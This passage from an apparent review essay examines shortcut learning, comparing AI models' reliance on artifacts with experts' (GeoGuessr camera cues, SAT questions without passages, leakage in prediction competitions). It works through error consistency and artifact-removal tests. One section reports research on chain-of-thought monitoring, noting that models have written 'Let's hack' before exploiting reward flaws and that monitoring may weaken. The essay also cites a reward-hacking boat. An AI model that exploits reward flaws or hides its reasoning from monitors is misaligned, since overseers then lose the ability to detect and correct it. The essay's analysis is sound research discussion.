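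So Zerilli and colleagues seem to have been right about the psychology, at least for people who know nothing about how the decision-maker works. Bonezzi and colleagues restrict their conclusion to such people. A hospital's safety officer or an engineer who has studied the model might judge differently. The ratings also measure how well people felt they understood, not how well they actually did. Most importantly, a demand can have a mistaken motive and still be reasonable. Someone who learns that judges are as hard to understand as algorithms could ask less of algorithms or more of judges.

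### From accepting experts to accepting models

Hill (2024), in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the reasoning of Zerilli and colleagues as premises and a conclusion. The same can be done for shortcuts:

1. Experts reach some of their right answers through artifacts and proxies.
2. We accept experts as decision-makers all the same.
3. If we accept a fault in an expert, we should accept it in a model that does the task equally well.
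4. So we should accept models that take the same shortcuts as experts.

Experts take shortcuts in some fields, as the GeoGuessr players do, though how much they depend on them varies. But parity requires experts and models to depend on a cue to a similar degree, not just to both use it. Suppose a radiologist and a model each read 90 percent of scans correctly with the metal token in view. With the token covered, the radiologist's accuracy falls to 88 percent and the model's to 60. Both used the token, but the model depended on it far more, and their equal scores hid this. A claim of parity would therefore require testing experts and models under the same conditions with the artifact removed, as Buckner's rule about fair comparison also suggests.

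It is also unclear what we agree to when we rely on an expert. A patient who trusts a radiologist hasn't agreed to let the hospital's equipment influence the diagnosis, and would presumably object if they found out. Game designers don't accept an exploit just because a human uses it. We often tolerate experts' shortcuts because we don't know about them or have nobody better to ask. We also subject experts to second opinions, appeals and compulsory further training. If our acceptance depends on these safeguards, a model that matches the expert but lacks them falls short of the standard the expert meets.

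Zerilli and colleagues consider the objection that people face dismissal or prison for their mistakes and algorithms don't. They answer that machines need no such incentives because nothing can tempt them to behave badly. The boat that went in circles is hard to reconcile with this answer. It had no greed or ambition, but its training rewarded the wrong behavior, so it learned that behavior. Punishing a model may be pointless, but developers still need a way to find and correct what a bad reward has taught it.

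### When the same fault is worse in a model

Even if we knowingly accepted a shortcut in experts, it might be more dangerous in a model. Hill makes this objection about transparency. Suppose that people and AI systems can explain themselves equally well, and that both have hidden processes behind their explanations. People's hidden processes have so far been fairly safe. An AI system might follow an instruction to a disastrous end that no human decision-maker would pursue, such as turning the universe into paper clips, to use a well-known example. Its ability to offer plausible reasons afterwards would make the danger harder to notice. Hill's more practical worry is that while people will go on discriminating in familiar ways, a machine may invent new ones and hide them better.

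Hill's general claim is that hidden human processes are more "stable, uniform, and safe" than those of AI. People evolved slowly in similar surroundings, while AI systems change quickly and developers train them on very different data for different goals. The claim is plausible for basic perception and motives, but less so for the cues that experts pick up at work, since one GeoGuessr player may study camera blur while another studies road signs. Hill also accepts that there might be no relevant difference if there were only one, slowly changing kind of AI and long observation had shown it to be as predictable as people.

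In a direct reply to Zerilli and colleagues, the philosophers Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a higher standard in two kinds of situation. In one, understanding a failure requires knowing the details of the system's design. Their example is the crash of a Lion Air Boeing 737 Max that killed 189 people. The aircraft's stability software relied heavily on a single sensor, and when that sensor failed, the software responded to the false reading by pushing the nose down. From the intentional stance, one could say that the system "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it. That explanation doesn't help an engineer prevent the next crash, but knowing about the single sensor does. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that engineers can inspect and change an algorithm much more easily than anyone can a brain, so they bear more responsibility for how it decides.

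This applies well to shortcuts. "The model thought it saw pneumonia" is like "the system believed the plane was climbing", and it doesn't mention the token. A developer can erase the token from ten thousand scans and run the classifier on all of them overnight. No radiologist could get through such a test, and one who tried would remember some of the scans. We may reasonably expect more evidence about models simply because it is much easier to get.

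In the other situation, the features a network uses have no equivalent in human terms. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine an image classifier that recognises dogs partly by an arithmetic combination of four pixel values, one of them raised to the seventh power. No belief about dogs corresponds to that number. A separate program could approximately explain the classifier's decision in ordinary words, but nobody could check whether the explanation was faithful. Today's language models will explain nearly any decision in ordinary words, but the question of faithfulness remains, as it did when Claude described carrying the 1.

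People's decisions may also be easier for outsiders to understand than models' decisions. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* points out that we know the social norms behind human decisions, and can often use them to explain a decision when the person who made it can't. Peters, in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, adds that people who give reasons tend to hold themselves to those reasons afterwards. Experts' shortcuts can still do harm, and some may come from those shared norms. But both points suggest that when an expert and a model each fail to report the cues behind a decision, we may still understand the expert's decision better.

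### One shortcut in many copies

A radiologist who relies on a metal token affects the patients of one department, while a model that relies on the same token may affect patients in every hospital that installs the model. Research on hiring and lending has examined a similar problem. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) lists several names for cases where the same people lose out in one decision after another, including Creel and Hellman's "systemic exclusion". It also cites the worry about "algorithmic monoculture", in which decision-makers across a sector rely on the same algorithms.

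Creel and Hellman concede a good deal to the defenders of parity. A manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces has an absurd rule, but in their view this doesn't by itself wrong the people who miss out. Those people can apply to other managers, who have different rules, some just as absurd. If a single algorithm with a rule no worse than these replaces a thousand managers, the applicant meets the same rule everywhere, and that uniformity may shut them out of the whole line of work.

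The same reasoning applies to shortcuts in other tasks. Suppose five radiologists each misread one scan in ten, for unrelated reasons. If all five read every scan and the majority decides, they will get fewer than one in a hundred wrong. Five copies of a model with the same error rate, all misled by the same token, will still get one in ten wrong because they all make the same mistakes. Comparing one radiologist with one copy of the model would not reveal this difference.

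Experts' errors are not very independent. Radiologists learn from the same textbooks, and GeoGuessr players study the same guides, so a change in Google's cameras could mislead thousands of players at once. Buying models from several developers may also offer less protection than expected, because the image networks that Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann tested shared errors even more than people did. It is an open question how far this holds for the shortcuts of current language models.

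Zerilli and colleagues answer the argument from scale by pointing out that some people's decisions affect millions too. A supreme court's ruling binds every citizen, and a head of state can send an army to war. Higher stakes call for a higher standard, whoever decides. This is fair, but it concedes much of the critics' case. More is at stake when a model reads scans in a thousand hospitals than when any one radiologist does, so by the same principle the model should meet a higher standard. The proper comparison is with the profession as a whole, including the colleagues who disagree and the procedures that catch mistakes.

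Those procedures have their own weaknesses. Zerilli and colleagues mention a 1978 study by Langer and others of people who tried to jump the queue for a photocopier. The request worked better when they added "because I have to make copies", even though this didn't explain why they should go first. A committee that asks its members for reasons may be just as easily satisfied. And uniformity has one advantage, because a developer who corrects a model can send the correction to every hospital, which nobody can do with a profession's habits. But first somebody has to discover the shortcut, and if experts use it too, comparing the model with experts is unlikely to reveal it.

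## The case for testing reliance on the intended signal

Under the validity standard, researchers don't have to compare a model with experts. One experiment can often test whether the model relies on the intended signal and whether it reports its reasons faithfully. Suppose a researcher covers the camera blur in a picture of an Indian road and runs the model again. If the answer changes from India to Kenya, the model was relying on the blur. If its original explanation mentioned only the trees and crops, that explanation was unfaithful.

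### Convincing explanations are weak evidence

Judging whether an explanation makes sense measures only its plausibility, though it is quicker. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out scoring explanations against answers that people have marked as correct. We need faithful explanations of a model's mistakes as much as of its successes, and reference answers reflect people's ideas of what the model should have done. By the same reasoning, the overlap scores in *GeoRC* measure how much a model sounds like an expert.

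An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words a model supposedly relied on. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users learn to trust the model only when the highlights look sensible, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Researchers can test whether highlights are faithful by deleting the marked words and checking whether the model's answer changes. But this test assumes that each word contributes separately. If either of two words is enough for the model to reach its answer, deleting only one changes nothing.

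Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are similarly suspicious of chains of thought and want researchers to stop reading them as human thinking. A model that writes "aha" may only be imitating how people write when they solve problems. In their most striking experiment, they trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on mazes paired with the path a search algorithm found and a log of the algorithm's steps. For some models they swapped the logs, so that each maze came with another maze's log. Models trained entirely on swapped logs still solved mazes well, and accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped logs. So writing out steps can help a model find the answer even if those steps don't lead to it.

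In question answering, the same group found that models trained on incorrect traces with correct answers did better than models trained on correct traces. They also showed people a model's answers, with or without its reasoning. The participants couldn't check the answers, and seeing the reasoning made them more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was right.

These experiments show that a trace's meaning can be irrelevant, but not that it always is, and a model trained on deliberately scrambled logs is an unusual case. Kambhampati and colleagues recommend that users base their trust on checking the solution rather than on the trace. That is good advice for mazes, but a correct solution doesn't show that the model reached it for the right reasons. Someone who confirms that a photograph was taken in India still doesn't know whether the model relied on the crops or the blur.

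### What readable traces are good for

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) defend a more modest use of traces. They accept that traces are incomplete, but argue that a safety monitor can still be useful if traces sometimes reveal a model's plan to misbehave. For example, models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their reward.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a trace might reveal such things. The first is that a model may need to write out its reasoning to solve a hard task. A transformer processes text in a fixed series of layers, and a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through the text the model writes, so a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through the trace. People can usually follow it because models learn from human writing and tend to use words in their ordinary senses. The second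 reason is that a model may tend to write out its reasoning even on easier tasks that don't require it, though this is less dependable.

Many shortcuts are easy in this sense. Recognising a blur and answering "India" takes hardly any reasoning, so the model can do it without mentioning the blur in its trace. If the trace does mention the blur, the developer knows what to test next, but an omission is only weak evidence that the model ignored it.

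Even this limited use may not last. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) warns that recent models can do so much without written reasoning that the future of monitoring is in doubt, although its experiments suggest that training can make traces more informative. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring traces on legibility and on how much of the reasoning they cover. It advises developers not to train models on these scores, because measures tend to become less useful once they are targets.

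### What error consistency measures

If explanations are unreliable, one could compare a model's answers with an expert's, case by case. Error consistency, the measure that Geirhos and colleagues adapted for this purpose, is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), with c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

The observed agreement c_obs is the fraction of cases that both solvers get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is the agreement expected by chance, given their accuracies p₁ and p₂. The value of κ is 1 when the two solvers fail on exactly the same cases, 0 when their errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and negative when they overlap less.

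*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) points out that the measure counts two different wrong answers as agreement. If a photograph shows India and one player says Kenya while another says Peru, they count as agreeing. This can't happen with yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has to decide whether a scan shows pneumonia. Each scan carries the stamp of one of two hospitals. Most patients scanned at one hospital have pneumonia and most at the other don't, so the stamp alone, which is the artifact, gives the right answer 90 percent of the time. The appearance of the lungs, which is the intended signal, gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, and the errors from the two cues are independent. An "artifact model" answers by the stamp and a "signal model" by the lungs.

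The first expert follows the stamp, perhaps unknowingly, and so gives the same answer as the artifact model every time. Their observed agreement, c_obs, is therefore 1. The agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ is 0.18/0.18 = 1. The expert and the signal model are both right in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent of cases and both wrong in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 percent. Their observed agreement is 0.74, the same as the agreement expected by chance, so κ is 0. Anyone who used this expert as the standard would choose the artifact model.

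If we now replace each stamp with one chosen by coin toss, the artifact model's accuracy falls to 50 percent, while the signal model's stays at 80 percent. This test requires the correct diagnoses but not the expert.

A more realistic expert might follow the stamp on a random half of the cases and the lungs on the other half, and so be right 85 percent of the time. This expert agrees with the artifact model on all of the first half and 74 percent of the second, or 87 percent overall. The expert also agrees with the signal model on 87 percent of cases (74 percent of the first half and all of the second), so raw agreement does not distinguish the two models.

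The values of κ do differ. For the artifact model, c_exp is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78, so κ is 0.09/0.22, or about 0.41. For the signal model, c_exp is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.71, so κ is 0.16/0.29, or about 0.55.

| | Artifact model | Signal model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the real stamps | 90% | 80% |
| κ with an expert who follows the stamp | 1 | 0 |
| Agreement with an expert who uses each cue half the time | 87% | 87% |
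| κ with that expert | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy with random stamps | 50% | 80% |

The signal model is the better model, but its κ is higher only because of the accuracies. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that κ equals the share of answers one solver in effect copies from the other, multiplied by a factor for the mismatch between their accuracies. Our expert in effect copies half of each model's answers. The mismatch factor is about 0.82 for the artifact model and 1.10 for the signal model, so κ is 0.41 and 0.55. If the stamp were right 80 percent of the time and the lungs 90 percent, the two values would swap and the artifact model would have the higher κ.

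The measure is also noisy. Klein and colleagues calculate that even with 400 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for a true κ of 0.5 is about 0.2 wide, so a difference of 0.14 might well be due to chance. A model that is always right also has a κ of 0 with every expert who makes a mistake.

We can therefore use agreement with an expert to judge whether a model relies on the intended signal only if we already know which cues the expert uses. A κ near 1 suggests that the model reads the lungs if we know that the expert does, but it suggests that the model reads the stamp if we know that the expert relies on that instead. Without that knowledge, we learn only that the two behave alike. Agreement may still go along with better performance in practice, but we would have to measure that.

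Low agreement with humans isn't necessarily a fault either. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 vision models on object silhouettes. Thirty-four were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of these matched the error consistency that people show with one another. The other thirty may be using the outlines differently from people, or better.

### Changing the artifact or deleting it

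Randomizing the stamps also shows how much a solver depends on the artifact. The expert who uses each cue half the time would fall from 85 to 65 percent accuracy. In this example, accuracy falls four points for every 10 percent of cases decided by the stamp, so a 20-point drop means that the stamp decided half of them. This assumes that solvers keep relying on the stamps as much as before, but a radiologist who noticed that the stamps no longer made sense would stop using them.

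Deleting the stamps could give a different result from randomizing them. A model that follows the stamp whenever there is one and otherwise looks at the lungs would score 80 percent with no stamps, the same as the signal model, but 50 percent with random stamps.

Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, produced models that behave much like this. They trained three open-weight language models on multiple-choice questions in which "(Reward: 5)" always appeared next to the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" next to the others. When they deleted these labels, the models still answered 72 to 78 percent of the questions correctly on average. When they moved the 5 to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97 to 100 percent of the time, compared with about 12 to 16 percent for models trained without the labels. Training with the nonsense word "Florp" in place of "Reward" had the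 same effect. In a separate test, two of the models still followed the misplaced label almost every time when the prompt told them to ignore it.

Deleting the cue does reveal some problems. On a set of mathematics questions, models trained with a perfectly reliable label were only 32 to 41 percent accurate without it, compared with 81 to 87 percent for models whose training label was right half the time. The models trained with the reliable label had apparently also failed to learn the task. Jia and Wu recommend reporting accuracy without the cue alongside accuracy with a misleading one. Both measures matter for the imaginary hospital model, which will do as well as the signal model if every hospital removes its stamps before using it, but will fail if the stamps stay and the patients change.

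Relying on the intended signal can also reduce accuracy. With the real stamps, the artifact model is ten points more accurate than the signal model. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) estimates a model's error in a new setting as its ordinary error plus, for each cue, the extra error the cue causes when it misleads, multiplied by how often it misleads there. In the hospital example, the artifact model's error rate is the share of misleading stamps, while the signal model's is always 20 percent. The artifact model is therefore more accurate as long as fewer than one stamp in five misleads. A developer who could be sure the stamps would stay reliable might reasonably prefer it, but developers rarely control where people will use a model, and they may not know that the stamps matter.

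### Finding the cue in the first place

The most serious limit of artifact-removed tests is that experimenters can only randomise an artifact, such as a stamp, if they have thought of it. Human intuition is a poor guide to which artifacts a model might use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* describes a "same strategy assumption", the tacit belief that anything that performs like a human must solve the problem like a human. The rat experimenters thought about colour because people would have used it. The paper recommends never crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its performance equally well.

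One way to find unsuspected artifacts is to remove the intended signal and leave everything else. If a model can still answer, the remaining material must contain usable cues. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes training a language model on the text of some of a test's questions about images, without showing it the images, and then having it answer the rest. On one test of spatial reasoning, this training raised the model's score by 17.9 points. On another test, which requires specialist knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 52.3 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Some of those answers may reflect legitimate knowledge, so a high score without the images is a reason to look more closely at the questions.

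A high blind score also doesn't prove that a model ignores the image when it has one. But removing the image can reveal differences between models that ordinary scores don't show. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested six models on questions from two medical journals, with and without the images. Models with similar scores on the complete questions differed sharply without the images.

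Researchers can also automate the search for cues. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model read training examples without their labels and suggest superficial patterns, each written as a short program that detects it. They kept the patterns that predicted a label in two separate parts of the data. Then they had a language model rewrite examples to remove each pattern while preserving the meaning, and measured whether the tested classifier became less confident in the label that pattern had predicted.

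That last step is necessary because a cue can predict the answer without a model using it. In a well-known collection of sentence pairs, the word "never" is associated with contradictory pairs, but a classifier trained on them may not rely on the word. Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed nine of ten candidate patterns for one classifier and only six for another trained on the same data. They confirmed none for classifiers that labeled reviews as positive or negative. The method can still miss patterns that the language model doesn't suggest, and somebody has to decide which patterns are irrelevant to the task.

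Even when researchers correctly identify a cue, a model may be able to get the same information from other cues. Amazon developed a hiring tool that learned from past decisions to prefer men. According to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the tool could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college. A test that deleted only the names could have suggested that the tool ignored gender. Passing a test for one cue also gives little assurance that a model ignores unrelated cues. Mohammad and Younis studied eighteen vision-language models and found no clear relationship between a model's reliance on misleading text in an image and its reliance on misleading surroundings.

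### When the altered input is unnatural

A model may also fail an artifact-removed test because the altered input is unlike its training data. If a grey box covers the stamp and accuracy drops, the model may have relied on the stamp, or the box itself may have caused the errors. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, discuss a version of this objection by Hooker and colleagues. They reply that in one sense the cause is clear, because the researcher changed the input and the model's confidence fell. They worry instead that the size of the fall may depend on accidents of training. Suppose a classifier is trained to judge the sentiment of single words, and a researcher replaces a word with a blank marker. The marker never appeared in training for this task, so the classifier's response depends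 largely on factors such as its random starting values.

They remedy this by including inputs with missing parts in training, so that such inputs are no longer unusual. This reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. But the training has to happen before the test, so it doesn't help an auditor who receives a finished model.

An auditor can instead compare the misleading change with a harmless one that is just as unnatural. Mohammad and Younis erase an object from a photograph, such as a remote control from a living room, and leave the things that usually appear with it. They ask the model whether the edited picture contains a remote control, then whether it contains an unrelated object that is also absent. They measure reliance on the surroundings as the error rate on the first question minus the rate on the second. If the editing itself confuses the model, it should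 affect both answers, so the subtraction removes much of that effect. For misleading text, they compare a pasted sentence that denies the object is there with one that confirms it.

These measurements, made with 100 edited source images, predicted which models would make mistakes on unedited photographs. They also predicted which models a handwritten sticker on a real object would fool, with a rank correlation of 0.93 among nine models not used to develop the method. The researchers also used the measurements to choose a model for new images where most questions were misleading. On two image collections, the chosen model's error rate was 18.8 percent, compared with 30.4 percent when they chose by ordinary error alone. They had predicted a similar improvement on a third collection, but the method did not produce one.

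## Expert use of artifacts in games and examinations

To compare a model's cues with an expert's, we first have to find out which cues the expert uses. GeoGuessr players are unusually open about theirs, which they publish in guides and memorise from flashcards.

### What GeoGuessr players call "meta"

A Swedish trio released GeoGuessr in May 2013, and by October 2023 it had an official world championship in Stockholm, as the Taipei Times (2023) reported. Players guess a location on a world map and earn up to 5,000 points a round, with more points for closer guesses. PC Gamer's *'This time I'm actually cooked'*, a report on a World Cup final, describes three kinds of match. Players can move along the road in one, have to stay in place in another, and can't move, pan or zoom in the third. Players who can't go looking for a road sign have to rely on what the picture shows, which always includes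 some trace of the camera that took it.

GeoGuessr players call the details they learn to recognise "meta". The hobby player exponixio, in the blog post *What kind of GeoGuessr player are you?*, distinguishes details that a visitor to the country would also see from details that exist only in the game. Only the second kind are artifacts, at least for someone who wants to recognise real places. Players don't always separate the two. GeoHints, a player-made catalogue of metas, has sections on camera generations and faults in the sky alongside sections on bollards and road lines.

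The examples below come from the Plonk It guide, from exponixio, and from Sam Patterson, the competitive player quoted on Willison's blog.

| Cue | Why it is in the picture | What it tells a player |
|---|---|---|
| Camera generation | Google has changed its cameras over the years, and most countries have images from only one or two types | Dull colours and a greyish sky suggest the third generation, which rules out countries without it |
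| Camera height | Google mounts the camera lower in some countries because of privacy concerns | In Switzerland, roadside corn can be almost as high as the camera |
| The Google car | Part of the vehicle is visible | A grey truck, often with a snorkel, suggests Kenya |
| Follow car | Another vehicle drives behind the Google car | Nigeria or Tunisia |
| Rift in the sky | Software joined the photographs badly | Senegal, Montenegro or Albania |
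| Season | Google photographed the whole country in a few months | Kyrgyzstan always looks like autumn or winter |
| Coverage | Google has no official images of many countries | The player can ignore those countries |

Skilled players combine these cues with ordinary geography. Exponixio describes a friend who recognised Guatemala within seconds from the Spanish on the signs and the rack on the Google car. The language narrowed the choice to a group of countries, and the rack distinguished Guatemala from the rest. Patterson's flashcard deck has hundreds of entries, and the kinds Patterson lists (road lines, power poles, bollards, architecture, license plates) are all things a traveller could use.

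Some players refuse to learn camera cues. Exponixio advises anyone who wants to learn about the world to avoid meta and train their visual memory instead. But meta may be hard to avoid. Plonk It calls season an "unavoidable" coverage clue, because a country photographed only in autumn has a distinctive look whether or not the player thinks about why. Someone who has played many rounds in Kyrgyzstan may sincerely believe that they recognise its landscape, when part of what they recognise is the season in which Google photographed it. They might struggle to place a phone picture of the same valley taken in summer.

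The guide also warns about "fake metas", unreliable clues that spread among players. One is that white flowers by a Baltic road mean Estonia. The flowers grow throughout the Baltic countries, but they appear more often in images of Estonia, particularly those from the third-generation camera. The clue therefore works a little better than chance in the game, and Plonk It suggests using it when nothing else separates the candidate countries.

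### Players' spoken reasoning

Guides show which cues players know about, but not how often they use them. For *NAVIG*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected videos in which five popular YouTubers explain their guesses as they play. They extracted the nouns from the players' reasoning and removed irrelevant ones by hand, which left fifteen frequently mentioned clues. Roads, cars and poles were among the most common, as was the language on license plates, signs and houses. The fifteen also included natural features such as mountains and trees.

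Such a count can't measure how much players depend on artifacts. The word "car" might refer to a parked car with a yellow license plate, which is a feature of the country, or to the Google car, which is a product of the photography. Players can also base a guess on a cue they never mention, and because they have to keep talking during a video, they may mention cues that didn't affect their guess.

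The way Zhang and colleagues selected their material probably also hid some shortcuts. They kept 1,120 of 2,637 rounds, excluding, among other things, games with a time limit under 30 seconds, transcripts shorter than 100 words, and guesses that scored below 3,400 points. These rules are sensible for collecting detailed explanations, but a player who recognizes India from the blur of the Indian camera can explain the guess in fewer than 100 words.

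They then gave the transcripts to OpenAI's GPT-4o, together with the images and the correct locations, and had it write a brief chain of reasoning for each. They instructed the model to hide that it knew the answer and to give observations about natural features, man-made structures and landmarks. The prompt didn't mention the camera. The reasoning for a street in Ashkelon, Israel, lists palm trees, flat roofs and neatly paved roads. Readers can't tell from it whether the player relied on the roofs or on the car.

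Models trained on these rewritten explanations learned to write out reasoning about climate and architecture. The best version of the full system, which also had access to maps and a guidebook, had an average error of 965 kilometres on one test set, compared with 1,124 for the same model without these additions. The explanations seem to have been useful, but they are a poor record of how experts decide, because GPT-4o wrote them to fit a known answer. The champions who wrote their own explanations for Talreja and colleagues did mention the camera.

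### Models against champions

Models have been close to strong players in skill for some time. Willison, in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, describes a five-round match from April 2025 between Patterson and OpenAI's o3. Patterson made the better guess in three rounds, but o3 won narrowly on points because it was much closer in the other two. Patterson also gave o3 pictures with false camera coordinates stored in their files, an artifact that players of the game never see. For a scene in the coffee-growing Andes, o3 read the coordinates, which pointed to Bangkok, and rejected them as obviously wrong. A few pictures are weak evidence, but in this case o3 relied on the landscape rather than the misleading coordinates.

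In a larger comparison, *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested 23 vision-language models as agents that could turn, zoom and move through an offline copy of Street View. Forty-two of the locations came from the grand finals of the 2023 and 2024 World Cups, where the finalists' guesses were on record. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, while the better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770.

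The score falls exponentially with distance. GeoGuessr doesn't publish its formula, so Mao and colleagues used one that players and earlier researchers had worked out. For a guess *d* kilometres from the right place on the world map, it is approximately

score = 5,000 × exp(−*d* / 1,492).

By this formula, a score of 4,770 points corresponds to an error of 70 kilometres, and 4,352 points to an error of 207 kilometres. A guess 500 kilometres off earns about 3,580 points, so in a medium-sized country, a player who recognises only the camera and clicks on the middle of the map can collect most of the available points. Champions need better evidence than the camera to get within 70 kilometres, though small differences in the Google car sometimes identify a region or even a single road, according to Plonk It.

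Mao and colleagues warn that the conditions were not matched. Taking the better of two guesses makes the human score higher than one champion would achieve alone, and the players could place their guess on an interactive map, while the agents had to state coordinates without one. But the players had one minute per round, while the agents could take up to 40 steps. The 23 models don't include GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, so the gap may already be smaller or gone.

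Many agents did badly because they never gave an answer. Across all models, 46 percent of the championship rounds scored zero, mostly because the agent ran out of steps or said it didn't know. On a separate set of 80 locations, GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points overall but 4,324 on the rounds it answered. A low average can thus reflect caution more than poor geography, although any guess would have earned more than no answer.

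The championship rounds had been broadcast, so the models might have seen them in training. The models' ranking was almost the same on the separate set of 80 locations used as a check, and 19 of the 23 scored higher there than on the championship rounds. This suggests that memory of the broadcasts did not help much.

The benchmark removes some artifacts and leaves others. Mao and colleagues hid Street View's address box and road labels and cut off internet access, but the pictures still have Google's cameras, cars and seasons. Another of their experiments unintentionally approximates a test with artifacts removed. When they cut each view to its top or bottom half, Claude Opus 4.8 kept 98 percent of its score, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 33 percent. Removing the lower half would normally remove the blurred car, and removing the upper half would remove most of the sky, so the result makes it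 less likely that Opus depends heavily on any single cue of this kind. It could still do so, because colour and resolution mark the camera generation in every part of the picture. A proper test would give champions and models the same places photographed with an unfamiliar camera and compare how much their scores fell.

### Leakage in prediction competitions

In GeoGuessr, the rules allow players to use clues from the camera, and their aim is to win a game. Prediction competitions are a more awkward case, because their organisers usually want a method that will work elsewhere. Contestants build a model from data with known answers and submit predictions for cases whose answers the organisers have kept back, and the best score wins regardless of how it was achieved.

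*Leakage in Data Mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) defines leakage as information about the target that a model should not legitimately have. In the crudest case, the model receives the answer itself as an input, such as being told that a day is rainy when it has to predict whether it rains that day. Usually the leak is less obvious. A column may have been filled in after the event that the model is supposed to predict, or the order of the records may reflect how somebody assembled them. A large class of artifacts is therefore what data scientists call leakage. Whether a piece of information is legitimate depends on what will be available when people use the model, much as the legitimacy of using camera blur depends on where the photographs will come from.

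One example in *Leakage in Data Mining* is the KDD Cup of 2008, a competition to detect breast cancer from features of X-ray images. Patients' identification numbers were highly predictive of cancer, probably because the organisers had merged data from several sources, some with many more cancer patients than others, and had given each source its own run of numbers. A patient's number would then have indicated which source they came from, just as the metal token on a chest X-ray indicated the hospital. The winning team, from IBM, found and reported the pattern. Two of its members, Rosset and Perlich, later helped write the paper.

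In a 2011 competition, experts did extra work to exploit a leak. The organisers of the IJCNN Social Network Challenge, hosted on Kaggle, gave contestants a large network of anonymous users and intended them to predict further connections from the pattern of existing ones. Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein recognised that the network came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They collected their own copy of part of Flickr's network and matched its users to the anonymous ones by the structure of their connections (*Link Prediction by De-anonymization*, 2011). For many test pairs, they could then look up whether the link existed. They used ordinary prediction for the rest and won.

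The winners openly described their method as a way to game the contest. They were also very good at the intended task, and few people could have matched two such huge networks. Like the players who build statues in a video game for experience points, they understood both the task and the scoring rule, and saw that they could score well without doing the task as intended. But their score was a poor measure of how well anyone could predict new connections in a network whose links nobody had yet observed. An observer who treated the winning entry as a model of expert reasoning about social networks would mostly have learned how to look up the answers.

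### Reading questions without the passage

Human test-takers also learn to exploit the way a test is written. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) gave students reading questions from the American college admission test, each with five possible answers, but withheld the passages. The students did much better than the 20 percent expected from guessing. The researchers concluded that the reading section measured, to a substantial degree, something other than understanding of the passages.

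Answering correctly without the passage doesn't show that students ignore it when they have it. The same limit applies to tests that withhold the images from vision-language models.

Freedle and Kostin (1994), who worked for the company that produced the test, made a similar reply in *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?* They studied what makes some reading questions harder than others under normal conditions. If students mostly ignored the passages, difficulty should depend on the wording of the questions and options. Freedle and Kostin found that features of the passage, and of the relation between passage and question, explained much more of the difficulty than the wording did. They took this as evidence that students use the passages when they have them.

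The two findings are compatible. Suppose a student gets 40 percent of the questions right without the passages and 75 percent with them. Most of the variation in difficulty might then come from the passages, while cues in the questions would still help the student considerably. Freedle and Kostin's result counts against the claim that the test fails to measure reading, but it doesn't show that the cues are harmless, since two students who read equally well could differ in how well they exploit them.

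In *Answering the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions Without the Passages*, Powers and Wilson Leung (1995) studied how students do this. Students again scored above chance on a revised version of the test. Their strategies included choosing answers that were consistent with the other questions and inferring the missing passage's theme from the whole set of questions. For example, if one question asked why a naturalist distrusted museum specimens and another asked what the naturalist learned by watching birds at dawn, a careful reader could infer that the passage probably favours fieldwork and use this to answer a third question about the author's attitude.

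Inferring answers from hints scattered across the questions is real verbal reasoning, and a college might be glad to admit a student who is good at it. It still isn't the skill the exam section is meant to measure. It works only because someone wrote several questions about one passage and printed them together, so by the definitions used here it rests on an artifact. But it is a much better sign of ability than picking the longest option, since the skill will carry over to other tasks even if these particular hints won't. A report that the student "used shortcuts" would hide this difference.

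### Flawed questions can also mislead

Guides for examiners list many mistakes in multiple-choice questions. Some give the answer away, as when only one option fits the grammar of the question or the correct option is much more detailed than the others. Students learn to look for these clues, and they also learn that in medicine, options with words like "always" or "never" tend to be wrong. Other mistakes, such as a vague question or a confusing double negative, make a question harder for reasons unrelated to the subject.

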